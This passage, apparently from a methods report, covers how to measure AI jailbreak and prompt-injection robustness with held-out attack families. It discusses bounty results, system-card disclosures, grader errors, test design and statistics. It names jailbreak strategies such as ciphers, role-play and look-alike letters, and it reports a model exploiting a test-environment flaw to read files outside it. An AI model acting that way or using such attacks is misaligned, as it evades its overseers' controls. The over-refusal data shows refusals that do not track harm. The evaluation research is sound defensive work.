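| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0 |

These counts are too small to rank the newer systems. If the production version were as vulnerable as the oldest one, a split at least this favourable to it would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a gap that large between them and the oldest system would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. So there is reasonable evidence that reading both sides of the exchange helps, but much less that the production version beats the other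 two newer systems.

The rate per query also depends on the attackers, since someone who sends thousands of small variations lowers it without making the system safer. The bounty's questions and payments changed between rounds, and the filters protected different models.

The zero for the two-stage version also needs correcting. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. They don't name the experts there, but elsewhere in the paper they thank the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and the research group FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system. Their comparison of the four systems still uses the counts in the table. More skilled or better-equipped attackers may therefore be able to break a system even when bounty participants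 find no universal jailbreaks.

Getting past a filter does not always help the attacker much, though, because the attack can also make the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the new attacks to a set of difficult science questions, and the model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. They are still concerned, because such a large difference between two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that reduces accuracy even less.

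To compare their classifiers with less effort, the researchers used about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, all by people whose work was not in the training data. Two red teamers can easily use the same technique, so this split holds out people but not families of attack. The best probe missed about 1.4% of these attacks. None of the attacks had been designed to beat the probe, so the later red teaming of the production version was the more demanding test.

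### What developers disclose about training attacks

Readers of a system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model, need to know which attacks the developer trained the model on, whether the robustness tests used different attacks, and whether outside testers chose their own.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) answers the second question unusually clearly. One test used a fixed set of jailbreaks, half of them from an automated attacker that had produced no training data. Another used attackers that converse with the model and adapt to its replies. OpenAI describes these attackers as held out and quite different from those used in training. Astra did better than earlier models, which OpenAI reasonably treats as promising evidence that robustness carried over to held-out attackers.

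Testing with a held-out attacker is still weaker than testing with a held-out perturbation family. An average over both halves of the fixed set could also hide a difference between them. For example, a model that refused 99% of the familiar half and 85% of the other half would score 92%.

Comparisons with older models are also skewed. OpenAI built the fixed set from attacks designed to jailbreak its earlier models, and notes that those models' lower scores are expected. Choosing attacks that beat the old model makes the new one look better, even if both are equally vulnerable to attacks chosen some other way. In a separate account of Astra's safeguards, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. If OpenAI built that set the same way, some of the gap comes from how it chose the prompts.

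Measured gains against prompt injection can depend on the source of the attacks. OpenAI trains against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also uses it for internal tests, so the test attacks nearly match the training attacks. In these tests, the failure rate on instructions hidden in outside material fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra, a 94% drop. On 1,810 attacks that the security company Gray Swan supplied from its public competitions, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a 69% drop. Outsiders chose these attacks, but the competitions took place months before Astra's release, so nobody had adapted the attacks to Astra.

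Outside testers can also find failures that have little to do with clever attacks. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's next flagship model before its release in November. An early variant rarely refused requests about evading biological screening when the separate biological classifiers were switched off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request. The full production system had refused them throughout. The first result surprised OpenAI, but the second variant's perfect score is weaker evidence because OpenAI knew what to fix.

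Anthropic's recent cards place more emphasis on who carried out the attacks. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June 2026, covers internal and external red teaming of the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Another Anthropic card has separate sections on outside red teaming, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty for prompt injection. Outside testing has also exposed behaviour other than jailbreaks. A partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment, which Anthropic rated as low in severity.

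Readers who know who attacked a model may still not know which attacks it was trained on. Sharma and colleagues list general types of attack used to train the Constitutional Classifiers, such as translation and paraphrase, but withhold other details for security. Security is a fair reason not to publish the attacks themselves, but OpenAI's card shows that a developer can disclose whether a test attacker was held out of training without helping anyone copy that attacker.

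Google's public statements are less specific. Google DeepMind (2025) described an automated system that constantly attacks its Gemini models to find weaknesses, and Google says this technique has significantly improved Gemini's protection against prompt injection. The claim is hard to interpret without knowing whether the same system also produced the test attacks. Google DeepMind commits only to consulting external parties "where required or appropriate", which does not guarantee that outsiders will choose their own attacks.

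### New families, stronger searches and more attempts

When a model does worse in an outside test than in the developer's own, the attackers may have used a new perturbation family, searched harder within an old one, or made more attempts. An open-ended challenge usually changes all three.

The number of attempts is the easiest to isolate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

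P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Gray Swan's 8.5% over 15 attempts would then correspond to only 0.6% per attempt. The same 8.5% could also arise if attackers always succeeded in 8.5% of the scenarios and never in the rest, so that extra attempts made no difference. Reporting the success rate after different numbers of attempts distinguishes these cases. OpenAI does this for its multi-turn attackers, and the Gray Swan results cover 1, 10 and 15 attempts.

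The formula also gives a rough check on the prompt-injection results. Converted to single attempts, the Gray Swan rates fall from about 2.1% to 0.6%, a 72% reduction. This is still well below the 94% reduction in OpenAI's internal test, so the number of attempts probably doesn't explain the difference. The attacks may have come from less familiar families, or people in a competition may have searched better than GPT-Red. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

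Researchers can measure the effect of a stronger search by keeping the family and the number of attempts fixed and changing only how the attacker looks for prompts. A simple version is to replay old prompts and then run the same attack afresh. The CHASE defender resisted collected PAIR prompts much better than prompts from a live PAIR attack. Researchers can measure the effect of a new family by keeping the attacker and the budget fixed and comparing families the developer trained on with ones it did not. As with any transfer ratio, they also need to run both kinds of family on an untreated model.

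When the only evidence comes from a challenge, sorting the successful attacks afterwards gives some indication of whether they belong to a new family. The winning strategies in Anthropic's demo included ciphers, role-play, replacing sensitive words with innocent ones, and prompt injection. None was new, and Sharma and colleagues had trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication. The demo's universal jailbreak therefore looks more like the result of persistent search, over more than 300,000 chats, than of a new family of attacks. The reconstruction attacks found later are a better candidate for a new family, although they also combine familiar elements.

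### How the grader changes the measured rate

All of these rates depend on someone deciding which answers are harmful, which can be contentious. Shortly after Fable 5 launched, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed a claim that someone had jailbroken the model. Anthropic has since published an early draft of a scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is.

In the paid bounty, nine reports scored at least half as high as an unprotected model on more than six of the ten questions. No report matched an unprotected model's full level of detail on more than five. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful attackers had mainly exploited the grader. Some reworded a question until it was practically harmless, and others produced very long answers that collected points through volume. In the public demo, the grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions.

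*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic graders with human judgements of the same responses. Five used the same underlying language model, so differences between them came mainly from their procedures. The sixth, HarmBench, used its own trained classifier.

JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, was the most accurate grader. It agreed with people on 92.3% of one dataset and 95.2% of the other. StrongREJECT, the grader used in the CHASE study, came second with 89.5% and 93.0%. JailbreakBench's grader, which gives a single verdict, did noticeably worse.

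The second dataset contains 330 responses that are not outright refusals, and people judged 73 of them to be successful jailbreaks. The number of errors each grader made can be calculated from Mu's figures.

| Grader | Successful jailbreaks recognised | Failed attempts counted as successes | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | 73 of 73 | 0 of 257 | 22.1% |
| JADES | 67 of 73 | 10 of 257 | 23.3% |
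| StrongREJECT | 65 of 73 | 15 of 257 | 24.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 55 of 73 | 30 of 257 | 25.8% |

The reported rates are close because the errors partly cancel. They stop cancelling when successful attacks become rare, as a developer hopes they will. If t is the true success rate, r the share of successes a grader recognises and f the share of failures it wrongly counts, then

measured rate = r × t + f × (1 − t)

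Suppose a defence cuts the true rate on responses like these from 50% to 1%. Measured with JADES, the rate would fall from 48% to 5%. With JailbreakBench's grader, it would fall from 44% to 12%, which makes the undefended model look safer than it is and the defended one much less safe. The errors would be smaller for a model that mostly gives plain refusals, which are easier to grade.

If a grader's error rates stay the same, it shrinks every gain by the same factor, r − f, which cancels in the transfer ratio because the ratio divides one gain by another. The grader distorts the ratio only if its error rates differ between families or models. That is quite possible, since a grader may mistake a fictional story for compliance more often than it misjudges the response to a garbled string.

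Mu's ranking of the graders uses only two datasets, both in English and each made by a team that had also proposed one of the graders. JADES could have had an advantage on its own developers' dataset, but it also came first on the one made by JailMeter's developers. The human labels are imperfect because people sometimes disagreed about whether an answer had failed, partly succeeded or fully succeeded. Mu counted partial successes as successes, and a stricter rule would lower the true success rate and could change how each grader compares with it.

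## How to design held-out perturbation families

The six steps in designing a held-out test are to group perturbations into families, split the families between training, tuning and testing, make them comparably difficult, search each one thoroughly, work out how much the result depends on the choice of families, and plan their replacement. The order matters because a sensible split requires knowing which perturbations belong together, and a designer who sets the difficulty after seeing the results can influence those results.

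### Group perturbations by mechanism and effect

Mechanism is the easiest way to sort a long list of candidate perturbations, because the code that produces each one shows how it works. Reading the code can also reveal accidental mixtures of perturbations. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved ImageNet-C's images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so every image with Gaussian noise also has some JPEG compression. Mintun and colleagues applied their corruptions in memory instead, and warn that this choice can change results, especially for fine-grained corruptions.

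Sorting by mechanism misses look-alikes, such as the overlaid copies of a picture that resemble motion blur. The designer therefore also has to measure effects. Laugros and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021). A model's robustness to a corruption, R, is its accuracy on corrupted pictures divided by its accuracy on unaltered ones. To compare corruptions 1 and 2, one trains three copies of a network: m₁ with corruption 1 on half of each batch, m₂ with corruption 2 on half of each batch, and m₀ with neither. The overlapping score is

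O(1, 2) = max{ 0, ½ × [ (R₂(m₁) − R₂(m₀)) / (R₂(m₂) − R₂(m₀)) + (R₁(m₂) − R₁(m₀)) / (R₁(m₁) − R₁(m₀)) ] }

where R₂(m₁) is the robustness of m₁ to corruption 2, and so on. Each fraction is a kind of transfer ratio: the gain on one corruption from training on the other, divided by the gain from training on it directly. A score of 1 means that the two corruptions are practically interchangeable as training data. A score of 0 means that, on average, training on one does nothing for the other.

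Scoring all of ImageNet-C's corruptions with two network architectures took thirty trained models and two weeks on one GPU. The two architectures gave very similar scores. Noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped strongly, so ImageNet-C gives a lot of weight to one kind of robustness. The table shows the effect on four methods that score well on the benchmark. Its values are error rates as a percentage of AlexNet's, so lower is better.

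| Method | Noises, blurs and pixelation | Other seven corruptions | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

Every method improved more on the eight overlapping corruptions than on the other seven. Border, which paints over the edge of the picture, and obstruction, which paints over a square inside it, are new corruptions that don't overlap with anything in ImageNet-C. Three of the four methods did worse on them than the standard network.

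That last result follows partly from selection, because the researchers chose border and obstruction for having no overlap. They suggest adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it overlaps with none of those already there. This prevents double counting, but a test made entirely of such corruptions would probably underestimate how much robustness carries over to a typical unfamiliar change. For held-out families, it seems better to exclude those with high overlap, keep the rest, and report the overlap beside each result.

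The score also averages two directions that can differ greatly, although only transfer from the training family to the test family matters. In the perceptual training study by Laidlaw and colleagues, L2 training gave 76% of the robustness to JPEG attacks that training on JPEG attacks gave, while JPEG training gave only 4% of the robustness to L2 attacks that L2 training gave. Without the division by ordinary accuracy, the score is 0.40, which describes neither direction well. A developer who trains on L2 attacks should treat the JPEG attack as a look-alike, but one who trains on JPEG attacks can reasonably hold out L2.

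Mintun and colleagues selected the corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar by distance in a feature space, which requires only one trained network and so takes much less compute than measuring overlap. But distance measures only resemblance, and inferring the effect of training from it sometimes fails. Blue sample noise was far from ImageNet-C by this measure, yet training on noise nearly halved the error on it. An overlap experiment would probably have caught this. A sensible compromise is to screen a long list of candidates by distance, then measure overlap between the remaining candidates and the training families.

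A clustering algorithm can then use the scores to form the groups. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros and colleagues formed six categories by grouping corruptions with similar overlap profiles. They added groups until the average correlation between profiles in the same group passed 0.5. One category was still a mixture, so the designer has to check the groups.

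Researchers have no agreed way to measure the distance between prompts, but they can still run the overlap experiment on them. In the *MixAT* comparison, robustness from training on persuasive prompts transferred almost fully to PAIR and TAP but only weakly to GCG. A developer who trains on persuasion should therefore put PAIR and TAP in the same group as the training prompts, even though different algorithms produce them.

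### Split whole families between training, tuning and testing

Mintun and colleagues suggest thinking of the perturbations themselves as a small dataset, where the model has to generalize from the augmentations it trains on to the corruptions it is tested on. ImageNet-C then has only 15 test examples, and several augmentation methods combine only about ten basic operations. With so little data, a developer who tunes on the test corruptions can easily overfit to them.

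The remedy is a separate validation set, as elsewhere in machine learning, but its perturbation families must differ from those in the test set. ImageNet-C's own validation corruptions don't meet this standard because they resemble the test corruptions, as Mintun and colleagues object.

Research on domain generalization shows what can happen when developers choose a model by its test results. Researchers in this field train a model on several kinds of data, called domains, and test it on another. They might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then test on sketches. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared nine training methods on seven datasets. For every method and test domain, they trained models with 20 random settings and chose the best in three ways. The table compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimization (IRM), which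 looks for features that work equally well in every training domain. In Colored MNIST, one of the seven datasets, the relation between a digit's colour and its label changes between domains.

| How the model was chosen | Ordinary, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | Ordinary, all seven datasets | IRM, all seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused examples from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
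| Leaving out each training domain in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Accuracy on the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

On Colored MNIST, choosing settings by test accuracy raised IRM's score by 18 points and put it almost 12 points ahead of ordinary training. IRM had no lead when settings were chosen on held-out examples from the training domains, and a two-point lead when they were chosen by leaving out each training domain in turn. Choosing by test accuracy also moved IRM's average across all seven datasets from one point behind ordinary training to slightly ahead. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reject selection on the test domain as a valid way to benchmark methods, and they argue that a method without its own rule for choosing settings is incomplete.

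Colored MNIST is an extreme case. On the other six datasets, choosing by test accuracy raised the average score by only 1.2 points for ordinary training and 0.5 for IRM. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found similar gains of 0.07 to 1.26 points. The gains shrank by 35% to 79% when one setting was chosen for three test domains instead of one. Testing on several families therefore reduces the inflation from choosing by test accuracy but doesn't remove it.

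Even a gain of one or two points can change a ranking. If twenty equally good models have scores on the test families that differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of one point, the top-scoring model will score about 1.9 points too high on average.

With few families, the designer can rotate which one is held out. With six groups, the designer would hold out one for testing, choose the settings by leaving out each of the other five in turn, and repeat this for every test group. That takes 30 training runs for each candidate setting, plus the final models. In the table, choosing settings by leaving out training domains gave worse models than the simpler method, which counts against this approach. But most of that loss came from Colored MNIST, and on the other six datasets ordinary training lost less than a point. The developer can use either rule, but has to fix it before anyone sees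 the test results.

Pretraining data should also count as training data when choosing what to hold out. Yu and colleagues compared training only a network's last layer with training the whole network. When they started from a ResNet-50 trained on labelled ImageNet pictures, training only the last layer gave higher accuracy on one set of household objects (67.9% against 65.5%), which suggests that much of the accuracy came from pretraining. When the starting network had learned without labels, training only the last layer did much worse (43.4% against 57.3%). They recommend starting from such networks or from scratch. The evidence is indirect, because training a whole network on a small dataset can also damage features that were already good. Their recommendation also lowers accuracy, so it suits comparisons between methods better than tests of a finished product.

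### Equalise the difficulty and keep the correct answer

A designer can match families by an untreated model's error rate on them, as Mintun and colleagues did. This takes little compute and doesn't involve the methods under test. But they matched only the average error. On individual corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar, the untreated ResNet-50's error ranged from 32.4% to 84.7%, so a method had much more room to improve on some than on others.

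Matching by an untreated model also doesn't show how much of the error training could remove. To measure that, the designer needs a reference model trained directly on the test family. Li and colleagues trained such a model on LAION-C's distortions, and it gained 43 points on stickers and 10 on the luminance checkerboard. A new method that gained five points on each would have achieved about 12% of the possible improvement on stickers and 50% on the checkerboard.

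Kang and colleagues used this kind of reference to choose severities. For each attack, they measured the accuracy of directly trained networks at repeatedly doubled strengths. They then kept the six strengths whose accuracies came closest to those for the L∞ attack. For Gabor noise, this meant choosing six of ten strengths between 6.25 and 3,200. The attacks are then similarly difficult for a defender who prepared for them, which is the right comparison if the aim is to measure how much accuracy a defender loses by not knowing the attack. This method requires many extra training runs, so a small team may have to settle for the untreated baseline.

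The reference model must never become the model under test, and it shouldn't influence how developers train that model. A safe arrangement is for the test designers to train the reference model themselves and publish only its scores.

People then have to confirm that the perturbation leaves the correct answer unchanged. For images, the designer can show raters altered versions of some pictures and unaltered versions of others, and drop any severity at which raters are much less accurate on the altered ones. At LAION-C's highest severity, either people or a standard transformer could only guess. Those results are useful for comparing people with models but hard to interpret as measures of robustness.

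A model could still find information that people miss, as the directly trained reference did, so results at such severities are worth reporting. They are better kept separate from the main score, because the model may be using the background or some other cue unrelated to the object.

For text, raters should judge whether each altered prompt still makes the same request as the original. Without this check, an attacker who makes a request harmless appears to have succeeded when the model complies. A prompt that people can read may also be unreadable to the model, so the designer should separately test whether the model can repeat or decode the text.

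### Search each family and add harmless controls

Random corruptions need only enough draws to give a stable average, but adversarial families need a search, and a weak search makes any model look robust. The designer should use more than one search algorithm, include one that doesn't follow the gradient, and increase the number of steps or attempts until the attack's success rate levels off. The designer should rerun the attack from scratch against every model, with the same budget for the treated and untreated versions.

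Two attack success rates are comparable only if the requests, the number of attempts and the definition of success are the same. Language-model studies often compare rates that don't meet these conditions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates often fail to support conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger, because the rates measure different things or measure them badly.

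Even in a well-run attack, a refusal doesn't show whether the model recognised a harmful request or refuses everything in an unfamiliar format. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two by applying the same encoding to harmless requests. It took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, replaced letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, and added a template telling the model that the text was encoded. The harm gap in the table is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, in percentage points.

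| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, encoded | Harmless, encoded | Harm gap, plain | Harm gap, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% | 82 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% | 81 | 61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% | 79 | 45 |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% | 37 | 28 |

Llama refused harmless encoded requests as often as harmful ones, so its refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful. Scoring only the harmful encoded requests would hide this and rank Llama as the safest of the four models. That ranking would also be unreliable, because the models differed by only 8 points on those requests, and four identical models would typically differ by about 4.

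Zhang and colleagues also tried the template with ordinary, readable text. Llama's refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 10% to 83%, while Qwen's hardly changed. For Llama, most of the test's effect came from the announcement that the text was encoded, so the test would belong more with suspicious-looking instructions than with altered characters. A designer who combines several changes should test each separately, or they may mislabel the family.

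The choice of encoding also matters. When requests were written in Unicode mathematical bold letters, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, a gap of 18 points. Mistral refused everything, but it couldn't decode the characters, so its refusal rate doesn't measure safety.

Automatic graders introduced more errors. One counted a response as a refusal when it only repeated the encoded text. Another, meant to detect successful jailbreaks, flagged 61% to 70% of responses to plain harmless requests. Running the grader on harmless inputs is an easy way to find such errors.

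Some developers may accept a model that refuses all encoded text, since few legitimate users send it. Zhang and colleagues take no position on this. A developer who adopts that policy should describe it as blocking a format, because these refusals give no reason to expect good judgement on other formats. Refusing all translated requests would be unacceptable, because many harmless users send them.

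### Treat the family as the unit of statistics

A benchmark with hundreds of thousands of images can still provide very little evidence about unfamiliar perturbations if it includes only a few kinds. Li and colleagues made LAION-C large enough that a 3% difference between two models would be statistically significant. More images reduce the uncertainty about performance on its six distortions, but a claim about unfamiliar distortions in general still has a sample size of only six.

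AugMix's results on ImageNet-C-bar show how large the difference can be. The table gives the reduction in error compared with the ordinary ResNet-50, calculated from the published results.

| Corruption | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Blue sample noise | 25.4 |
| Single-frequency noise | 11.6 |
| Concentric sine waves | 8.4 |
| Caustic refraction | 3.6 |
| Checkerboard | 3.3 |
| Perlin noise | 1.9 |
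| Sparkles and inverse sparkles | 0.1 and 0.3 |
| Plasma noise | −0.5 |
| Brown noise | −1.3 |

The interval follows from the ordinary formula for a mean, with n = 10 families:

- mean gain = 52.8 / 10 = 5.3
- standard deviation = √(601 / 9) = 8.2, where 601 is the sum of squared differences from the mean
- standard error = 8.2 / √10 = 2.6
- 95% interval = 5.3 ± 2.26 × 2.6, or about −0.6 to 11.1

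The factor is 2.26, from the t distribution, instead of the usual 1.96 because there are only ten families. The interval includes zero, so these ten results are compatible with no average gain over a wider population of similar corruptions, although a useful gain is more likely.

Mintun and colleagues repeated the training five times, and the average error varied by only about 0.2 points between runs. An interval based on those runs would be roughly 5.0 to 5.6. That interval is correct for exactly these ten corruptions, but anyone who wants to know about other corruptions needs the wider interval, which spans about twenty times the range.

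The t interval is only rough, because one result, for blue sample noise, is much larger than the rest. This noise resembles a corruption in ImageNet-C, and without it the mean falls to 3.0 and the interval becomes −0.3 to 6.4. Mintun and colleagues also chose the families because they were unlike ImageNet-C, so they are not a random sample. It is impossible to calculate how well such a selection represents the changes a model will encounter in use, so the interval is best read as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

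Comparing two treated models on the same families can be more precise, because some of the variation cancels. AugMix's error was lower than Patch Gaussian's on nine of the ten corruptions, by 4.2 points on average, with an interval of 0.3 to 8.0. So the evidence that AugMix beats Patch Gaussian on such corruptions is somewhat stronger than the evidence that it beats no treatment.

If gains vary this much between families, narrowing the interval to ±3 points takes about 30 families. Adding close relatives of existing families helps less than adding unrelated ones. For example, if a benchmark has eighteen corruptions in six groups of three, and gains within a group have a correlation of 0.67, it contains about as much information as eight independent corruptions, since 18 / (1 + 2 × 0.67) = 7.7. A simple precaution is to average within each group first and calculate the interval from the group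 averages.

Many teams can't test 30 families, especially for adversarial attacks. They can still publish the result for every family, so that readers can see whether one family largely determines the average and can regroup the results if they disagree with how the families were divided.

### Plan for ageing

Once researchers publish a family, developers can train on it, either deliberately or by collecting web data that contains it. Li and colleagues ask people not to train on LAION-C except for analysis, but the images and code are public, so web crawlers can still collect them. A family can therefore be held out for an older model but not for a newer one, so evaluators should report with each result when the family became public and when the model's training data ended.

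Keeping some families private slows this down, but outsiders then can't check whether the test has correct labels, sensible severities or families that are separate from training. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a standard public benchmark partly to prevent shifting evaluation criteria and selective reporting, and frequent secret changes would bring both problems back.

A reasonable compromise is to publish half of the families with their code and give the other half to an independent organisation. The designer can also publish a cryptographic hash of the private files, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them. After a year or so, the organisation releases the private half and replaces it with new families. Everyone can then check the old results, and new results still come from unseen families. If newer models improve much more on the public half than on an equally difficult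 private half, developers have probably fitted their models to the public half.

Private prompts need more care, because sending them to a hosted model shows them to the company that runs it. The organisation needs to either get the company to agree not to store or train on them, or run the model itself.

Replacing perturbation families breaks comparisons over time unless the designer runs some unchanged older models on both the old and new tests. Their scores show how much of any change comes from the test. The designer should also choose the replacements without looking at which ones current models fail. A set chosen because the old model fails on it will make the next model look better, as in OpenAI's comparison of Astra with its predecessors.

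Developers can overfit even to a private test if they query it often enough. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed 20 queries for each method when selecting on the test domain, and prohibited using the scores to decide when to stop training. They also mention a differential privacy technique that adds random noise to every reported score. Developers then learn little about the hidden test from a small rise in the score, so the same data can serve for more queries.

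### A reporting template

The template below lists the information a reader needs to judge a claim of held-out robustness. The image example is the AugMix re-test, and the language example is Tülu 3, whose developers published checkpoints from several stages of training. Zhang and colleagues compared the checkpoint after supervised training on example answers with the final model, which went through two more stages.

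| Item | ResNet-50 with AugMix | Tülu-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison model | ResNet-50 with standard augmentation | Same model after supervised training only |
| Families in training | Blends of rotated, shifted and otherwise altered copies | Public recipe, still to be searched for encoded text |
| Families in tuning | ImageNet-C possible, ImageNet-C-bar impossible because it came later | Unknown |
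| Test families | Ten corruptions | One usable encoding, look-alike letters |
| Separation from training | Feature distance from ImageNet-C, with one probable look-alike | Not measured |
| Difficulty control | Same average error for an untreated model, no trained reference | Same requests in plain text |
| Correct answer unchanged | Designers judged the pictures readable | Letters look the same to people, and the model can decode them |
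| Search | None, random corruptions | None, fixed encoding of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests |
| Gain on the familiar test | 8.9 points on ImageNet-C | Harm gap from 55 to 80 points in plain text |
| Gain on the test families | 5.3 points | Harm gap from 20 to 46 points when encoded |
| Transfer ratio | 0.60, or 0.34 without the look-alike | About 1.0 |
| Interval over families | −0.6 to 11.1 points | Impossible with one family |
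| Harmless or unaltered inputs | No loss of accuracy in a separate test | Refusals of harmless encoded requests fell from 79% to 48% |
| Test families public since | 2021 | Look-alike letters are a long-known trick |

Based on these entries, AugMix probably helps on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C, but how much it helps depends heavily on which corruptions the user encounters. ImageNet-C tests corruptions that resemble AugMix's training augmentations without duplicating them, because AugMix excludes ImageNet-C's corruptions by name.

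Tülu's ratio of 1.0 looks excellent, and the improvement on encoded requests is real for these prompts, but its interval of 14 to 38 points accounts only for the choice of prompts. Two other encodings showed similar gains, but the model repeated the encoded text too often for the grader to be reliable. If the evaluation had left out harmless requests, the training would have seemed useless or slightly harmful, because refusals of harmful encoded requests fell from 99% to 94%. The final model still refuses almost half of the harmless encoded requests. Nobody can tell whether this family was held out until someone searches the training data for encoded text.
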